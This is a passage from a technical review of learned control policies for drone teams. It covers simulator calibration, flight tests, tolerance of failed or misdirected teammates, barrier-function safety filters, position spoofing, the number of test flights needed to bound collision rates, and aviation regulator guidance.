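With a time step Δt of 0.02 seconds, predictions of 0.98 m/s and 1.00 m/s give a correction of −1 m/s². A small set of networks learns these corrections, and the team then trains in the low-compute simulator with the corrections applied. Teams trained this way earned more reward than teams trained without corrections in all 24 combinations of four tasks and team sizes from 3 to 18 drones.

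The calibration uses one drone at a time, so the correction has no information about teammates and cannot represent downwash. The method has also not yet been tested on a real aircraft, because every test used the detailed simulator instead.

The choice of command also affects the transfer. *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Matoses Gimenez and colleagues, 2025) compared several types of command in simulation for drones carrying a load on cables. Velocity commands gave the smallest errors but caused dangerous oscillations. The drones never learned to take off with commands for total thrust and rotation rates. The researchers chose commands for accelerations and rotation rates, and let a conventional controller compensate for the pull of the cables.

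### Teams that have flown

Batra and colleagues flew up to eight Crazyflies with learned policies. In one task, two groups of four swapped places by flying through each other. The networks had about 1,000 parameters, few enough to run on the drones' own processors. The drones reached 4 m/s, compared with 1 m/s for a conventional controller on the same task. Some drones hit each other or the ground and recovered, so the flights show recovery from light collisions as well as collision avoidance.

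In *Collision Avoidance and Navigation for a Quadrotor Swarm*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained drones to fly among obstacles. Whenever a simulated drone collided, they saved the situation from 1.5 seconds before the collision and started later training flights from it. Without this practice, 12% of drones collided instead of 5%. In simulation, the method worked with 32 drones and obstacles in 80% of the grid cells, but the real flights used eight drones and obstacles in 20% of the cells.

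Chiu and colleagues moved all the sensing and computing on board. Six Crazyflies flew 10 m courses through obstacles in a warehouse and outdoors, and the researchers describe the collision rates as near zero. The narrow-gap flights mentioned earlier used one drone with its neighbour inputs removed, so they don't show that a team can pass through such gaps.

Three later sets of flights cover other tasks:

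- In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), three or five Crazyflies flew to their goals at a fixed height among obstacles. Every drone arrived without contact in 17 of 18 flights. The closest two drones came in those flights was 0.18 m between centres, and their propellers touch at 0.13 m.
- In *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit Using Predictive Spatio-Temporal Observation via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a team surrounded a moving aircraft outdoors, among static obstacles and without a collision.
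- In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), real drones raced each other using policies trained in simulation. These drones were rivals, so the flights say little about teamwork.

All of these teams flew without further training on the real aircraft. Many of them had outside help that a team in the field would lack:

| Flights | Source of positions | Where the policy ran |
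|---|---|---|
| Batra and colleagues | Motion capture | On each drone |
| Chiu and colleagues | On-board sensors and radio reports | On each drone |
| Zeng and colleagues | Motion capture | On each drone |
| *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* | Motion capture | Ground computer |
| *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit Using Predictive Spatio-Temporal Observation via Deep Reinforcement Learning* | On-board laser scanners and shared estimates | On each drone |
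| *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | Motion capture | Desktop computer |

Motion capture gives every drone accurate positions in one coordinate system, the same information that satellite errors and spoofing corrupt. A good flight with motion capture is therefore evidence about the dynamics and the policy, but hardly any evidence about how the drones would handle false observations. Even in the outdoor pursuit, the drones got the target's position from shared estimates instead of detecting it themselves.

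### One aircraft misdirected, then switched off

Of these teams, only the one flown by Zeng and colleagues is reported to have included a drone deliberately made to work against the others. Its three 0.6 kg drones together carried a 1.4 kg load on one-metre cables. They shared a policy trained with MAPPO, and each observed its own state, the load and the target, but not its teammates.

The researchers replaced one drone's policy with another controller and made it pull the load 0.7 m outwards and later push it 0.3 m inwards. The other two drones compensated. The researchers then switched the first drone off in flight. It fell and hung beneath the load, but the remaining two could still move and turn the load, except in one direction of rotation that two cables cannot control.

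A policy that observed all the drones did worse in both situations:

| Situation | Measure | Observes the load only | Observes all drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone misdirected | Position error | 0.28 m | 0.42 m |
| | Orientation error | 9° | 30° |
| One drone switched off | Position error | 0.67 m | 1.50 m |
| | Orientation error | 50° | 73° |

Both policies learned about equally well in training, so the training results did not reveal this difference. It probably arises because a lost or misdirected teammate produces inputs that were absent from the better-informed policy's training, while the other policy receives no such inputs.

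A navigating team can only partly copy this. Each drone can infer what the others are doing from the load's movement, but drones flying separately have no such link and would collide if they ignored their teammates. The interference was also a pair of fixed movements, not an attack optimised to do harm. The load's position came from motion capture, so a false position would have misled all three drones at once.

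### Swarms already in service

Military swarms are in use, but little is public about how their members coordinate. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 article from The Economist, covers several systems. The evidence behind each capability varies:

| System | Capability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pasika, from Sine Engineering | Drones fly to a chosen area, keep in radio contact and wait for instructions | In use in Ukraine; one operator calls it highly effective |
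| Swarmer | One operator controls three drones | Reports of a first success in September 2025 |
| Swarmer | Swarms of up to 25 drones | The company's account of its own tests |
| Nemyx, from Auterion | Several drones act in quick succession on one operator's choice | A video from the US Department of War |
| Nemyx | Another drone takes over when one is lost | A statement by the company's head |

None of this shows whether any of the coordination is learned. A programmer could write, in a few lines of code, a rule for replacing a lost drone. Some of these systems use AI to navigate or recognise objects, which is separate from deciding how drones act together. The accounts contain no independent figures for collisions or failed missions, so they cannot replace tests of a learned policy.

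Russian V2U drones coordinate by a simple visual rule, in which each drone recognises the one ahead of it by the colour of its wings. According to The Straits Times, a drone that loses sight of its predecessor may act out of turn and cause its followers to do the same. As with ORCA, an error can spread between drones even without a learned policy.

### A filter between the policy and the aircraft

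Since a learned policy can fail in ways that testing misses, designers often add a safeguard that doesn't depend on it. A safety filter checks each command and changes it if it would lead to danger. Many filters use a control barrier function h, a formula that is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the command. The function α is zero when h is zero and grows with h. The inequality therefore lets h fall quickly far from danger, only slowly close to danger, and not at all at the edge, where h is zero.

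Suppose a drone must stay at least 1 m from a wall and can change its speed immediately. If d is its distance from the wall and v is the speed at which it approaches, then h = d − 1, and h falls at rate v. With α(h) = h, measured per second, the inequality becomes v ≤ d − 1. The drone may approach at up to 4 m/s when it is 5 m away, at up to 2 m/s when it is 3 m away, and not at all when it is 1 m away.

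If the policy's command breaks the limit, the filter looks for the nearest command that respects it:

minimise ‖u_safe − u_policy‖² subject to ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0

Real drones need time to brake, so Chiu and colleagues use a function that includes their speed. For two drones it is

h = √(2(a₁ + a₂)(d − D)) − c

where a₁ and a₂ are the drones' greatest accelerations, d is the distance between them, D is the smallest permitted distance, and c is the speed at which they approach each other. The square root is the highest closing speed from which they can still stop in time.

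Suppose two drones are 1 m apart, each can brake at 2 m/s², and the minimum separation D is 0.2 m. The square root then gives a closing-speed limit of about 2.5 m/s, so 2 m/s is safe if both drones brake. If one has stalled or its controls have failed, its acceleration should count as zero. The limit then falls to about 1.8 m/s, and 2 m/s is too fast. A filter should therefore treat a suspect teammate as an obstacle that won't brake, and set a still lower limit if that teammate might accelerate towards the team.

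Filters need a model of the aircraft and must run fast enough to keep up with the flight, and sometimes no permitted command exists. They can also hinder a team that has never trained with one. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) sent three Crazyflies through two shared waypoints. A team that had trained with the filter finished in 12.95 seconds. A team that used the filter only in flight took 25.29 seconds, because the filter kept one drone away from the others at a waypoint, so that drone had to come round again. This compares single recorded flights, but it fits the earlier results in which ground robots with a filter avoided collisions but ran out of time.

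Another approach is to use the filter in training and leave it out in flight. But if the filter works perfectly in training, the policy never experiences a near-collision and doesn't learn how to get out of one. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* therefore also teaches the policy what the filter would do in near-collision situations that the training flights never reached. The paper proves a limit on the collision probability, provided the training covers the situations that the drones meet. Flying without the filter saves computing power, but bad commands are no longer corrected.

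### When the filter receives the same false position

A barrier function's guarantee applies to the distance the filter uses, which may differ from the true distance. Suppose the drone in the earlier example is 3 m from the wall and its policy commands 4 m/s. With the correct distance, the filter reduces the speed to 2 m/s. If a false position puts the drone 5 m from the wall, the filter calculates a limit of 4 m/s and lets the command through, so the same error causes both the policy and its safeguard to fail.

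Barrier methods often need the true state, which is unavailable when satellite positioning is unreliable. Zongo and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer robust training. But the two approaches can be combined, and the barrier filter can allow for a known error by keeping a larger distance.

The larger distance reduces how many drones can pass through a junction. With the error budget of 60 m in each horizontal direction, each drone's reported position can be off by about 85 m. To guarantee that two drones are actually 100 m apart, the filter would have to keep their reported positions 270 m apart. At 20 m/s, one drone could then pass a junction every 13.5 seconds instead of every 5.

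A better remedy is a measurement that doesn't come from the satellite receiver. Two drones could measure the distance between them by timing a radio signal. If their reported positions are 210 m apart but the radio signal gives 150 m, something is wrong, and the drones can slow down before they know which position is false.

Distance alone can miss an error, though. If the drones are 150 m apart and one position shifts by 60 m at right angles to the line between them, the calculated distance rises only to about 162 m, and ordinary position errors could easily hide that 12 m difference. Measuring the distance to several neighbours, or over several seconds of flight, would make a missed error less likely. A hostile teammate could also falsify its part of the radio exchange, but not the readings from a laser scanner or radar on the other drone.

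The sensor has to reach far enough, and the software has to use its readings. The small range sensors on Chiu and colleagues' drones work up to 2 m. Because these sensors never detected teammates in the simulator, the software used in real flight replaces a reading with the 2 m maximum when another drone is in the field of view. If the software relies on the teammate's radio report to decide this, a false report could make the drone discard a correct reading of a nearby obstacle. A test that alters the reports and monitors the range inputs would show whether this can happen.

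When the measurements disagree, the drone needs a fallback mode. Hovering is a poor choice if it relies on the false position, because the drone will drift as the error changes. Holding attitude and descending slowly requires less information, but the area below must be clear. Drones that may enter the fallback together also need separate altitudes or landing places. Pressure sensors can maintain the altitude separation without satellite navigation.

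An attacker who can trigger the fallback can stop the mission, so the designer must measure how often it starts in normal flight and how long the team takes to resume. The designer should then run the tests on the whole system with the filter and fallback switched on. A second set of tests with both switched off shows how much the team depends on them.

### How many clean flights are enough

Suppose a team has an unknown probability p of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in each simulated flight. If the flights are independent, the chance of seeing none in n flights is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that 95% confidence leaves open is the one for which this chance is 5%:

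p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 100 clean flights, as many as in the main study of false positions, p could still be about 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean flights, and more if the test allows any NMACs:

| NMACs allowed in the test | Flights needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,750 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |

The tester must choose the row before starting, because adding flights after each failure until the results look acceptable would give a bad team extra chances to pass. Each flight counts once, however many drones it contains, because the drones in one flight affect each other.

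A team needs to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If its true NMAC rate is 1 in 2,000 flights, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 flights without one. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. Whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on the operation. At that rate, a company making 1,000 team flights a day would have about one NMAC a day.

Rare faults need fewer test flights if the team knows how often they occur, though this reasoning does not work for attacks. If a sensor fault occurs in at most 1 flight in 100, an NMAC rate below 10% during the fault keeps its contribution to the overall rate below 1 in 1,000 flights. Showing this takes only 29 flights with the fault present and no NMAC.

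Real flights are too few for this kind of proof. The 17 successes in 18 flights reported above are compatible with a failure rate as high as 24%. Real flights are more useful for checking the simulator. If the smallest gaps in 20 real flights are clearly narrower than the simulator predicts, the 3,000 simulated flights don't represent the real aircraft, and the designer has to correct the simulator and repeat them.

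### An acceptance test for the four entry points

An acceptance test could combine these sample sizes with the threat models set out earlier. The numbers below are a proposal for a team of eight delivery drones, not an existing standard:

| Entry point | Tests in simulation | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 3,000 flights with position errors drawn from measured data; separate searches for harmful false positions from 1,000 different starting situations | No NMAC in the 3,000 flights; an explanation and a repair for every harmful case found |
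| Messages | 3,000 flights with realistic loss and delay; long outages at junctions; one sender with valid but false reports | No NMAC; arrivals and flight times within set limits |
| Team members | Each drone removed, stopped or misdirected at ten moments on every route layout | No NMAC among the others; the others still arrive or land safely |
| Training | Recomputed rewards, matching weight files, comparison with a separately trained policy | No unexplained difference |

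The searches for harmful positions don't give a failure rate, because the tester chose the cases because they were harmful. They show only whether each search could find a failure. The checks in the last row provide even weaker evidence because they can miss a backdoor, so that decision depends on who had access to the training.

Requiring a team to pass every row protects the operator. If a team's true rate is above the limit in even one of the 3,000-flight tests, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and therefore of passing them all. The requirement also makes a good team more likely to fail. A team with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 in both 3,000-flight tests has only about a 55% chance of passing both. As with the repeated maze tests, extra attempts weaken the protection. After a failure, the designer should find the cause, retrain the team, test it on new flights and report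 the earlier attempts.

Some tests can then move to real aircraft in a netted hall. The tester can use software on the team's own drones to add false positions while motion capture records the true ones. These tests can start with small errors, low speeds and wide gaps between drones. None of the flights described above included such a test.

The message tests must also cover conditions in which the team might fail. In simulated flights with eight drones, Chiu and colleagues reduced the rate of position reports from 50 to 5 per second, and whole-team success hardly changed. But at an average speed of about 0.5 m/s, a drone moves only 10 cm between reports at the lower rate, so the result doesn't cover faster flight or a complete outage. The researchers also warn that when reports are infrequent, a sudden change of velocity, for example after hitting an obstacle, could raise the risk of collision.

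### What aviation regulators ask for

Regulators have begun to publish guidance on learned functions, but it does not yet fit this kind of team well. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. The agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which the function will operate, show that the training data represent them, and verify the trained model. The second issue covered models that stay fixed after approval and were trained by supervised or unsupervised learning, but not by reinforcement learning.

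The Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap for AI safety assurance, also from 2024, distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in operation, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. It favours introducing AI step by step, beginning with uses where a failure does less harm. Neither document sets out a procedure for approving a drone team, and an applicant would need to check for later editions.

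Both documents give the designer reason to freeze the policy before the acceptance test and to write down the limits within which it applies, including the size of the team. When Batra and colleagues used a policy trained with eight simulated drones on a team of 32, collisions rose from 0.02 to 0.90 per drone per minute. Further training with the larger team reduced them to 0.16. Approval for eight drones should therefore not cover a ninth drone, new weights or a different position sensor until the team has passed the tests again.
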